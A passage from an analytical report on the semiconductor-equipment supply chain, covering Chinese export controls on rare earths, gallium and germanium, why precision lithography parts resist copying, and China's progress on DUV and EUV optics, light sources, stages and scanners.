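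Suppose the supplier's failure would also cost its customers €50 million in delays. Their expected loss is €1 million a year, five times the price of the safer material. The customers therefore have more reason than the supplier to pay for it, if they know the supplier depends on China. Letting Sindlhauser fail would warn other small companies but would not give them the money to act on the warning. A rescue that required the company to hold more stock, with its customers sharing the cost, would address part of the officials' objection, but it would not reduce China's incentive to list more companies.

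### Rare earths in magnets, coatings and lasers

The strongest permanent magnets, which suit the motors in a scanner's stages, consist mainly of neodymium, iron and boron. Rare earths make up about 30% of their weight. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium to help the magnets keep their strength when hot. Vacuum pumps and wafer-handling robots contain magnets too. Some of the hottest places require samarium-cobalt magnets instead.

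To coat the parts of an etch chamber with yttrium oxide, a coater usually feeds the powder into a hot jet of gas, which melts it and sprays it onto the surface. Coating one square metre to a thickness of 0.1 millimetres takes

$$10^4\ \text{cm}^2 \times 0.01\ \text{cm} \times 5\ \text{g/cm}^3 = 500\ \text{g}$$

or about a kilogram if half the powder misses. Makers of aluminium nitride, a common ceramic for heated chucks, usually mix in a few percent of yttrium oxide so that the powder fuses into a dense plate. Rival chuck makers in Japan may therefore depend on the same Chinese yttrium, much like four chuck makers that buy from one ceramic plant. The risk is real, because China has throttled its rare-earth exports to Japan, as Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Seltene Erden* reports.

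Other rare earths are used in optics. Small amounts of ytterbium or erbium let the glass in a fibre laser amplify light. Crystals of terbium and gallium keep reflected light out of some solid-state lasers. Cerium oxide polishes glass, though cerium is not on China's list of controlled rare earths.

### Gallium and germanium

Gallium arsenide turns electricity into light in the laser diodes in many sensors. Transistors made with gallium nitride switch high voltages quickly and waste little power, which suits them to power supplies. A tool contains very little of either material. The toolmaker usually buys the gallium inside a finished chip or diode and is several supply-chain tiers away from the refiner.

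Germanium is transparent to infrared light, so it makes good lenses and windows for heat sensors and for weaker carbon dioxide lasers. It absorbs more light as it warms, which warms it further, so it can't be used for a beam as strong as Trumpf's.

China makes nearly all the world's new gallium and more than half of its germanium. Both are by-products. Refiners extract gallium while turning bauxite into aluminium oxide, and get germanium from zinc ore or coal ash. Bauxite and zinc plants in other countries could add equipment to recover these metals, but the market is so small that few have found it worthwhile.

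### Why refining matters more than mining

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Its share is even higher for the heavier elements, such as dysprosium and terbium. Mines in Australia and the United States do not end dependence on China if their ore has to go there for separation.

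Rare earths are hard to separate because they are chemically so alike. A refinery dissolves them in acid and mixes the solution with an oily solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. Suppose each stage multiplies the ratio of two elements by 1.5. Turning an even mixture into one that is 99.9% pure means raising the ratio from 1 to 999, which takes at least

$$\frac{\ln 999}{\ln 1.5} \approx 17\ \text{stages}$$

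for a single pair. A plant that separates a dozen elements needs hundreds of stages, along with people who know how to keep them in balance. The Australian company Lynas separates rare earths in Malaysia, including some dysprosium and terbium, so the skill exists outside China. The missing part is capacity, and building it takes years.

### The rules in December 2026

Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, adding five more elements and some of the technology for processing rare earths. It also claimed authority over certain foreign-made goods, such as magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A €100 magnet made in Japan could have needed a Chinese licence because it contained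 ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. This claim resembles the American rules on foreign goods made with American parts or technology. Materials meant for the most advanced chips, or for the machines that make them, would have faced a case-by-case review.

China suspended the October package for a year as part of a deal between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists the package's six notices, which also cover some superhard materials, such as industrial diamond, and some battery materials.

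A separate Chinese rule from 2024 banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China has paused that rule too, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), but still bans dual-use exports to the American military.

| Rule | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences, April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including yttrium and dysprosium | In force |
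| Package of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some foreign-made goods, superhard and battery materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports to the US, 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports to the US military, 2024 | All dual-use goods | In force |
| List of 14 European organisations, July 2026 | All dual-use goods | In force, with applications for removal under review |

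China has not suspended its licensing requirements for yttrium, dysprosium and terbium, which affect chipmaking tools more directly than the controls it has paused. It agreed in the October talks to speed up rare-earth exports to Europe, according to The Brussels Times. Faster approval would help suppliers, but China would still learn as much from their applications.

### How much leverage does this give China?

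A general shortage would probably not stop the large toolmakers for long, because they need so little material. If each of the 535 systems ASML sold in 2025 contained 100 kilograms of magnets with 2% dysprosium, the magnets would weigh 54 tonnes in total and contain just over a tonne of dysprosium. They would take up about 7 cubic metres, so a warehouse could easily hold a year's supply. Price is no great obstacle either. If yttrium oxide rose to $500 a kilogram, the powder for a square metre of chamber lining would cost about $500, and the owner of an etch tool could outbid most other buyers.

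A cut-off of magnets would mainly affect new tools, because magnets already in machines do not wear out. Yttrium coatings wear away in use, so fabs would notice a shortage once they ran out of coated spares. Coaters can recycle powder that missed the part, and old magnets can supply metal for new ones, but coating eroded by plasma cannot be recovered.

China has much more power over a single small company. Once the company is on the list, it can't buy Chinese material without breaking Chinese law, and it rarely has the money to stock a year's supply. The formula for stretching a stock of neon also applies here. A three-month stock can last about seven months if recycling cuts the company's need for new material by a third and another refiner supplies a quarter of its normal use. That barely covers the shortest qualification times, and a new material may have to pass tests at the supplier,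 the toolmaker and the chipmaker.

The damage then depends on whether anyone else can do the company's work. If another coater makes the same part, the toolmaker loses some months at worst, but if nobody does, China can delay a machine worth more than €100 million by withholding a few kilograms of powder. Sindlhauser may or may not be the only company that can do its work, but China's licence files are a good place to look for companies that are.

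Using this power widely would also hurt China. Its fabs use machines from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, and depend on those companies for spare parts. Each cut-off also gives buyers a reason to sign long contracts with refiners elsewhere, and those refiners need such contracts before they can borrow to expand. The threat is therefore likely to weaken over several years, but suppliers still have to get through the next few months. Two-month suspensions of the restrictions are too short to qualify a new source. A company could use them to build up stocks, but a licence tied to a named customer and a stated use makes it hard to buy extra.

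## Why are these parts hard to copy?

Much of the skill in making parts such as mirrors and ceramic plates for chipmaking tools is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and contact with others and cannot fully write down. A competitor can therefore rarely copy a part just by measuring it and reading patents, even though patents describe many of the ideas behind such parts. The evidence suggests that this delays a determined competitor by years but does not stop it. Making hundreds of parts that are alike is also much harder than making one that works.

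### Learning to build a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It used the same main gas as Trumpf's drive laser but was far simpler. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the most basic version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins studied how other laboratories learned to make one. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their scientists. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He counted a transfer of knowledge as successful if the laser worked.

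Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Four of the 12 transfers he mapped involved people moving between laboratories for a longer period. In two cases, people tried to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. One group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

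Secrecy was part of the problem. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors had to know what to ask. But the scientists often did not know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant. Another design seemed to need electrodes machined precisely to a mathematical curve, which one laboratory found impossible. A second British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. So someone copying a part can waste months on details that don't matter, but may also find that the part is easier to make than its inventor thought.

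Collins admitted that he had picked a field that suited his argument, since the technique was too new for scientists to have learned it in their training. He also noted that a British and a French laboratory had built a more advanced version within six months of the Canadians. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire. Collins blamed at least some of that delay on missing tacit knowledge.

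### From warships to EUV machines

Copying saves on research and avoids the inventor's mistakes, but *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that these advantages have shrunk as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. To use stolen designs, a country now needs what the paper calls absorptive capacity: suitable laboratories, machine tools, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects.

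Germany matched Britain's revolutionary battleship, the *Dreadnought*, within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. China had more money than Germany and far better access to foreign technology, but 20 years after it launched its stealth fighter programme, its aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22.

Two of their shorter examples are closer to chipmaking parts. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The United States lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records from the 1980s and nearly all the experts had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

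Later events weaken the argument from both the propellers and the fighters. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union more accurate milling machines, so the Soviet Union could buy the capability it lacked. The comparison of fighters ends in 2018, and by most estimates China has since built hundreds of its stealth fighters, so a copy can be useful without matching the original.

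In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that even with a complete machine, China would not learn how to make the parts work together or keep the machine running. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, and each trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone. One of them caught an impending failure by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose.

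This argument applies better to a whole machine than to a part. A ceramic plate does not contain hundreds of thousands of components that have to work together, so a company that copies only the plate avoids much of the difficulty. Gilli and colleagues themselves accept that having a machine could help China learn faster about components and subsystems.

### What a copier has to learn

The process that made a part is hard to work out from the finished part. To make the ceramic plate in a wafer chuck, a company has to choose the powder, the additives, the pressure, the firing temperature, the rate of cooling and more. If there are ten such settings with three plausible values each, the number of combinations is

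$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

A good engineer can use statistics to narrow the search to a few dozen trials if the settings do not affect each other in complicated ways. An engineer from the original factory who knows that only two settings matter has nine combinations to try.

The copier also needs instruments about as accurate as the part. Suppose a mirror's surface may be wrong by 0.2 nanometres in total, and the instrument that checks it is accurate to 0.15, as Kürz estimated for Zeiss's in 2000. If the measuring and polishing errors are unrelated, the polishing error can be no more than

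$$\sqrt{0.2^2 - 0.15^2} \approx 0.13\ \text{nm}$$

If the measuring instrument were accurate to only 0.2 nanometres, the polishing would have to be perfect. Zeiss built its own measuring chamber for High-NA mirrors, and a company trying to copy them would probably have to build something similar before it could finish its first mirror.

Parts that companies design together are harder to copy separately. Ten modules form 45 pairs in which one module could interfere with the other, and 20 modules form 190. Trumpf would not have discovered its problem with reflected light by testing the laser without the tin. One module isolates the laser's first stage. ASML and Trumpf took nine months to turn a prototype of it into an industrial product, according to Trumpf's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*. Trumpf then sent the module to San Diego for testing with the rest of the source.

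The same applies to the materials a fab uses with the machine. Gilli and colleagues point out that photoresist makers tune their product to the dose of light it will receive, and have to limit the gases it gives off, which can contaminate the mirrors. Even an established toolmaker has to match its rival's machines. Bits&Chips' *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* notes that a Nikon scanner would need to align its patterns with layers printed by an ASML machine.

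Some faults appear only in a working fab. CSET says that refining a chipmaking tool takes years of testing and feedback from buyers, and that Chinese toolmakers have struggled to find fabs willing to help. A fab that can buy a proven machine has little reason to risk its wafers on a new one, although export controls may leave it no choice.

Low volumes slow all of this down. Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of its mirrors will fail in their first year. It needs to see about 300 mirrors survive the year without a failure, because

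$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

ASML's plan for 2026 requires about 390 projection mirrors. At that rate, Zeiss makes 300 in about nine months. A newcomer that made 30 a year would need ten years to make the same number.

Practice also makes production cheaper. In aircraft factories, the labour needed for each plane has often fallen by about 20% each time total output doubled. If the same were true of EUV optics, Zeiss's 180th set, which it had delivered by June 2022, would have taken about a fifth as much labour as its first, while a newcomer's fifth set would take 60% as much as the newcomer's own first.

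### Thirteen years late

ASML, Zeiss, Cymer and Trumpf needed about two decades to bring EUV into production, even though they could share knowledge that a copier would have to discover or steal. ASML began its EUV programme in 1997, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML. In 1998 it formed a research group with Zeiss and the British company Oxford Instruments, and in 1999 it joined EUV LLC, an Intel-led group that had committed $250 million to EUV research at US national laboratories.

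ASML shipped its first two prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006. Semiconductor Digest gives their specified speed as four wafers an hour. The engineers had expected optics to be the hardest part, but Zeiss showed fairly early that it could make the mirrors. The light source then delayed the work. In 2010 Cymer's source had about a third of the power that ASML's next machine needed to reach 60 wafers an hour.

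The forecasts below come from VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024), Hofman, Silicon Semiconductor and eeNews Europe's *Nikon tips 193 nm immersion tool, illuminator*.

| Who made the forecast | What they expected | Expected date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV LLC | A machine ready for a fab | 2004 | 2013, when ASML shipped its first production model |
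| Jos Benschop, head of ASML's EUV programme | Volume production | 2006 | 2019, when the first products went on sale |
| Cymer and ASML | Production-ready machines | 2010 | 2013, though still unfit for volume production |
| Nikon | Chipmakers using EUV | 2015 | 2019 |

EUV development also nearly ran out of money. In 2012, Intel committed $4 billion to ASML, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each, to pay for EUV research and shares in the company. In October 2013, chipmakers still put off their decision on using EUV by another six to nine months, according to *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013).

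A company copying EUV today should need less time than this, because it already knows that EUV works, which wavelength to use and how to produce that light. During the original development, an industry task force ranked EUV behind three other technologies in 1997, and companies spent years on alternatives that failed. In 2005 one conference speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". Engineers also kept improving DUV, which made EUV less urgent.

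A company trying to copy a part would still have to do the engineering, even if it knew the part could be made. ASML and Cymer showed in 2014 that a 250-watt light source was feasible, according to Laser Focus World (2017), but ASML did not have one ready for volume production until 2018.

### Nikon's working machine

Nikon built EUV machines too. Miura, Murakami and colleagues (2009) reported in *Nikon EUVL development progress update* that its research model, the EUV1, printed 32-nanometre lines across a full wafer. The optics had a wavefront error of 0.4 nanometres, less than half the 0.96 nanometres that the Maréchal criterion allows for a whole EUV system. The EUV1 had an NA of only 0.25, so its mirrors were easier to make than those in today's machines, but Nikon could clearly make EUV optics without Zeiss.

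Nikon kept one machine at its headquarters and put another at Selete, a Japanese research organisation, but never sold a production model. VerWey writes that Nikon withdrew in 2011 because of the cost. That date is doubtful, because Nikon's *The Future of 450 mm and EUV Highlighted at LithoVision* reports that the company was still working on EUV in early 2012 and had a design with an NA above 0.4. Nikon complained that light sources were still far too weak. It may have wound the programme down gradually.

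Politics and money probably mattered more than optical skill. The US government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese toolmakers, and the group's former head later wrote that this had prevented strong competition in EUV. Nikon also spent years on a rival technology that used electrons and dropped it in 2005. Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to get it to commit to EUV, but that was far less than the billions ASML received in 2012.

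ASML also organised the work differently from Nikon and Canon, which had dominated lithography until the mid-1990s. *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry* (Chuma, 2005) argues that ASML was better at dividing a complex machine into modules so that specialists inside and outside the company could contribute. Relying on suppliers' skills helped ASML beat companies that made more of their own hardware.

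Gigaphoton's later EUV source, with its Japanese drive laser, also failed to find a customer. Japanese companies have thus made both EUV optics and a powerful light source, though at different times and for different machines. This suggests that Zeiss and Trumpf are not the only companies that could do such work. But Nikon had decades of experience with lenses, and Gigaphoton and its partners had long experience with lasers, so a company without that background would find it much harder.

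### How a follower can catch up

A company can acquire tacit knowledge by hiring people who have it. CSET counted about 1,100 Chinese nationals working for toolmakers outside China. Few return, but those who do often get top jobs. Gilli and Gilli argue, however, that one engineer knows only a fraction of what a complex project requires, since more than 6,000 worked on the American F-35 fighter. Hiring engineers therefore helps less in copying a scanner than in copying a part, because a few experienced people may know most of what a factory needs to fire a ceramic or grow a crystal.

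Trade secrets can also be stolen. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a start-up founded by former ASML employees, had stolen secrets from ASML's software business. Stolen software is unusually valuable because a copy works as well as the original, whereas a stolen polishing recipe helps only a company with the right equipment and people. In 2023 ASML said a former employee in China had taken technical data, but it did not consider the loss material to its business. ASML had an interest in playing down the theft, though its claim is plausible if the data explained only part of how to build a machine.

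Stolen drawings can still start a successful programme. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine* describes how the scientist A.Q. Khan stole blueprints from a Dutch laboratory in the 1970s and used them to launch Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. But Khan had also worked with the technology in the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought many of the parts it needed from European companies.

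A government can also pay for methods that would bankrupt a company. If each attempt at an EUV mirror cost €500,000 and one in ten succeeded, a usable mirror would cost €5 million, and the six in a machine's projection optics would cost €30 million. That would be a terrible price for a company competing with Zeiss, but a government that cannot buy an EUV machine might accept it.

Money does less to increase output. If the factory can process 60 mirrors a year, it produces six good ones, enough for one machine. A second factory would double that, but it would need more polishing machines, instruments and trained staff, all of which are scarce.

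### One good part or hundreds

Collins counted a transfer as successful if it produced a working laser. One scientist told him that laboratories' big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. A fab could not use a machine that worked so rarely, even if it printed perfect wafers on the days it worked.

A prototype builder can make many parts and pick the best. Suppose a ceramic chuck plate has to conduct heat at a rate within 1% of the target, but the furnace produces plates that vary around it with a standard deviation of 10%. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 8% of the plates are good enough. The table shows how many plates the maker has to fire, on average, and how much that changes if it reduces the variation to 0.5%:

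| | 10% variation | 0.5% variation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plates that pass | 8% | 95% |
| Firings for one good plate | 13 | 1 |
| Firings for 400 good plates | 5,000 | 420 |

Someone building a single machine can accept 13 firings, but a supplier with orders for 400 plates needs to find out why the results differ.

Forecasts about copying often blur the difference between building a prototype and building a production machine. CSET's *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns* saw "little chance" of a Chinese EUV machine in the foreseeable future, but EurAsian Times recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. The prototype had not yet made a chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip*. It undermines the forecast, but a production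 machine also needs a steady supply of matching parts, including spares that a fab can install without readjusting everything around them.

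## How far has China got with lithography parts?

By late 2026 China was building immersion DUV scanners in small numbers and had a prototype EUV machine that produced light but had not made working chips. Optics were the weakest part of both. The leading Chinese DUV scanner reportedly uses a Zeiss lens, and the EUV prototype contains parts from old ASML machines.

Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, or from companies and local governments with a reason to exaggerate. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, explains that good news helps local officials and firms win money and recognition from Beijing, and that rumours of a Chinese 5-nanometre capability turned out to be false. But China also hides some of its progress. Scientists finished the EUV prototype in early 2025, and the outside world heard about it only that December.

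### Optics

The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the centre of Chinese work on lithography optics. In 2017 it passed a state review with a two-mirror EUV system that printed lines 32 nanometres wide. The institute put the system's wavefront error at less than 0.75 nanometres, inside the Maréchal limit of 0.96. A production scanner needs six projection mirrors, though, and six mirrors of that quality would miss the limit:

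$$\frac{0.75}{\sqrt{2}} \times \sqrt{6} \approx 1.3\ \text{nm}$$

Its mirrors have probably improved since then. One person told Reuters that the institute made the breakthrough that got the EUV prototype running, by feeding the light into the machine's optical system (*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). The optics still needed a lot of refinement, and the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because it was hard to get optics comparable to Zeiss's. In March 2025 the institute was offering lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries and up to 5 million yuan ($700,000) in grants and subsidies, so it was evidently short of skilled people.

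For DUV, the institute founded Changchun Guoke Precision Optics to turn its lens research into products. Gopptix, a Beijing optics company with ties to the institute, is expanding next to the factories of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. The crystal maker Castech spun off a third company, the lens maker Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, in 2022, and two funds linked to the electronics company Huawei have invested in it, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Castech has named both ASML and Huawei as customers.

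None of these companies has yet replaced Zeiss. Sources told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng, the Shanghai company behind China's most advanced scanner, uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but the lenses could have come from second-hand machines.

This would keep production low. An immersion scanner needs an immersion lens, and every such lens Zeiss has made went into an ASML machine. If Yuliangsheng takes its lenses from scanners already working in China, each machine it builds puts another out of service. China gains capacity only when the lens comes from a machine that a fab has retired or a dealer has imported.

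### Lasers for DUV

Beijing RSLaser Opto-Electronics is the leading Chinese maker of excimer lasers, and Huawei's investment arm also backs it. It has reportedly supplied lasers for older scanners from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's longest-established lithography company. According to TrendForce, a post on the Chinese finance site East Money says that SMEE's new immersion scanner also uses an RSLaser source. The post is weak evidence for the immersion laser, which must fire faster and hold its wavelength more tightly than the older lasers. Some of Yuliangsheng's prototypes still use foreign light sources.

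A Chinese laser that performs worse than Cymer's or Gigaphoton's could still be useful. A weak laser slows a scanner and an unreliable one stops it more often, but a fab can make up for both by buying more scanners. Buying more scanners would not make up for a poor lens, which blurs the pattern on every chip.

### Light for EUV

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up from a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, showed a tin-plasma light source at a Shanghai trade fair. The company's product page lists an output of more than 15 watts, a 1,000-watt drive laser and over 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). Staff at the fair said that about 90% of the parts were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away.

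Langdao does not state where it measured the 15 watts. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives a conversion efficiency of more than 2%, which offers a clue:

$$1{,}000\ \text{W} \times 0.02 = 20\ \text{W}$$

The plasma would then emit only about 20 watts of usable light towards a collector. In ASML's machines, roughly a quarter of the light emitted towards the collector reaches the scanner, so unless the real efficiency is well above 2%, Langdao must have measured its 15 watts close to the plasma. If a quarter of that reached a scanner, the scanner would receive about 4 watts, less than a hundredth of what the NXE:3800E receives.

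ASML's 250-watt source of 2018 let a machine process 125 wafers an hour. If speed is proportional to power, 15 watts at the scanner would allow about eight wafers an hour and 4 watts about two, which is in the range of ASML's 2006 prototypes. ASML took six years to raise its source power from about 10 watts to 250, so Langdao's timeline of three to five years looks optimistic for a source that a chipmaker would want. Langdao says a more powerful model has passed the proof-of-concept stage.

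Lin Nan, who once headed light-source technology at ASML, leads a second Chinese group, at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. Reuters found that the group had filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. In 2025 it reported a conversion efficiency of 3.4% with a solid-state laser. This is above the 3% at which such lasers might match the overall efficiency of today's sources, and it could mean that China doesn't need to copy Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser. But the group measured this efficiency in a laboratory plasma, using a laser too weak for a fab.

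Another approach, laser-induced discharge plasma, vaporises tin between two electrodes with a small laser, then heats it with an electric discharge. The equipment is simpler, but the discharge wears away the electrodes and is hard to scale up. *China's EUV breakthrough* (Li, March 2025) cited reports that Huawei was testing such a system in Dongguan, with trial production due in the third quarter of 2025 and a wider rollout in 2026. As of late 2026, nobody has reported any chips made with it. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* compares the technology to Western equipment of 15 years ago and says it is 20 times less powerful than today's. Only one scanner with this kind of source has ever shipped, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011.

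Some claims concern equipment that was never likely to print chips in volume. *Hefei-based Lumiverse reveals current status of EUV technology in China* (Chen, 2025) reproduces a South China Morning Post article about a desktop EUV source that supposedly helps to make 14-nanometre chips. A source that small is more likely to be useful for inspecting masks or wafers, which takes much less light than printing chips.

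Physicists at Tsinghua also want to make EUV light with a particle accelerator. Electrons circling in a ring give off far more light if they travel in bunches shorter than the light's wavelength, because their waves then add up in step. In 2021 the Tsinghua group and German colleagues demonstrated the principle at a ring in Berlin, with infrared light at 1,064 nanometres. EUV's wavelength is 79 times shorter, so the bunches would have to be that much shorter too, and the electrons would have to stay bunched turn after turn. A ring would also be the size of a building rather than a module, though it might supply several scanners at once.

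### Stages

Beijing U-Precision, which grew out of a Tsinghua research group, is the best-known Chinese maker of wafer stages. It has developed stages with two wafer tables, like ASML's, for SMEE's scanners. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, an anonymous defence forum member, tokenanalyst, posted a list that also credits the company with magnetically floating stages for EUV. The list includes Chinese companies working on carbon dioxide drive lasers, tin droplet generators, ion-beam machines and mirror coatings, but it gives no measurements for any of them.

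Stages may be a smaller problem than optics, though the evidence is indirect. The Financial Times's sources said Yuliangsheng still needed foreign suppliers for lenses and light sources, but did not mention stages.

The best official clue to how accurately a Chinese scanner can position a wafer dates from September 2024, when China's industry ministry listed a domestic 193-nanometre machine, without naming its maker. It can print features of 65 nanometres and line up layers to within 8. With k₁ at 0.3, the Rayleigh criterion gives the lens an NA of

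$$\mathrm{NA} = 0.3 \times \frac{193}{65} \approx 0.9$$

An NA below 1 means it was a dry machine, a generation behind the immersion scanners now on trial.

| | Published Chinese figure | ASML's machines in fabs |
|---|---|---|
| EUV drive laser | 1 kW (Langdao) | 40 kW |
| EUV output | Over 15 W, probably near the plasma | Over 500 W entering the scanner |
| Conversion efficiency | Over 2% (Langdao), 3.4% (Lin Nan's laboratory) | About 4.7% |
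| NA of DUV lens | About 0.9, inferred | 1.35 |
| Smallest DUV feature | 65 nm | 38 nm |
| Overlay (how well layers line up) | 8 nm | About 2.5 nm or better for immersion, 0.9 nm for EUV |

Overlay matters especially to China, because without EUV its fabs have to print the finest layers in several passes. Suppose a fab wants 20-nanometre lines with 20-nanometre gaps, and prints every other line in a second pass. If the second pass is 8 nanometres off, the gaps come out at 12 and 28 nanometres, and the lines may short-circuit across the narrow ones. An error of 2 nanometres would make the gaps 18 and 22.

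### The immersion scanner

Yuliangsheng began testing its immersion scanner in 2025. The company came out of SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), Huawei coordinates the wider effort. It invests in the suppliers and helps persuade fabs to try their machines. Few others in China could persuade them, because a fab that tries an unproven scanner risks its own wafers. Huawei has leverage because it is a large buyer of Chinese chips.

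In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. The plan was to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the first were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The Financial Times reported in September that Yuliangsheng would build 12 by the end of the year. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so the two reports probably describe the same programme. ASML planned to make about 130 immersion scanners in 2026.

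The trials are at an early stage. According to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*, SMIC is testing a "28-nanometre" model and reportedly hopes to make 7-nanometre-class chips with it by printing layers in several passes. The "28-nanometre" label refers to a generation of chips rather than the size of any feature. TrendForce adds that the machine is still working on simpler chips while engineers adjust it, and that SMIC still relies on ASML for production. Potkin's source said the machine remained far from matching ASML's models. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase argued that a few machines prove little until they have run thousands of wafers quickly, accurately and without breaking down. UBS puts the Chinese technology at about ASML's 2004 level, according to Stanciuc.

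SMEE's record is a reason for caution. The company started in 2002 and holds only 4% of the world market for i-line machines, which use 365-nanometre light to make older types of chip, according to CSIS. One Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia that a customer had kept an SMEE machine for a year without getting it to work properly. SMEE said in March 2026 that a customer was in the last stage of testing its own 28-nanometre immersion scanner, but this claim also comes from the East Money post.

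### The EUV prototype

The EUV prototype fills most of a factory floor in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. They first tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machine, so they made theirs many times larger to get more power. China had offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million yuan, about $420,000. Some recruits work under false names.

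The laboratory gets parts from older ASML machines and from second-hand dealers, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the real buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from DUV and EUV lithography machines while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed earn a bonus.

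This is a sensible way to build one machine, but another would need a new set of salvaged parts. The graduates learn how the parts fit together, but they don't gain the tacit knowledge needed to make them.

Analysts disagree about how much the laboratory has achieved. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) treats the prototype as a light source, a difficult first step. Reuters describes a machine whose light already passes through an optical system. Neither account reports that it has printed a test pattern, which would be the next milestone.

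The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China can avoid approaches that have already failed, but the 2028 target gives it only three years.

Little solid news has followed. Tom's Hardware reported that in March 2026 senior figures from SMIC, the memory-chip maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura publicly called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for a consolidated national effort. In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). SiCarrier is also investing in EUV, under the code name "Mount Everest", but TrendForce describes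 that work as early-stage.

### Is there an ASML machine in China?

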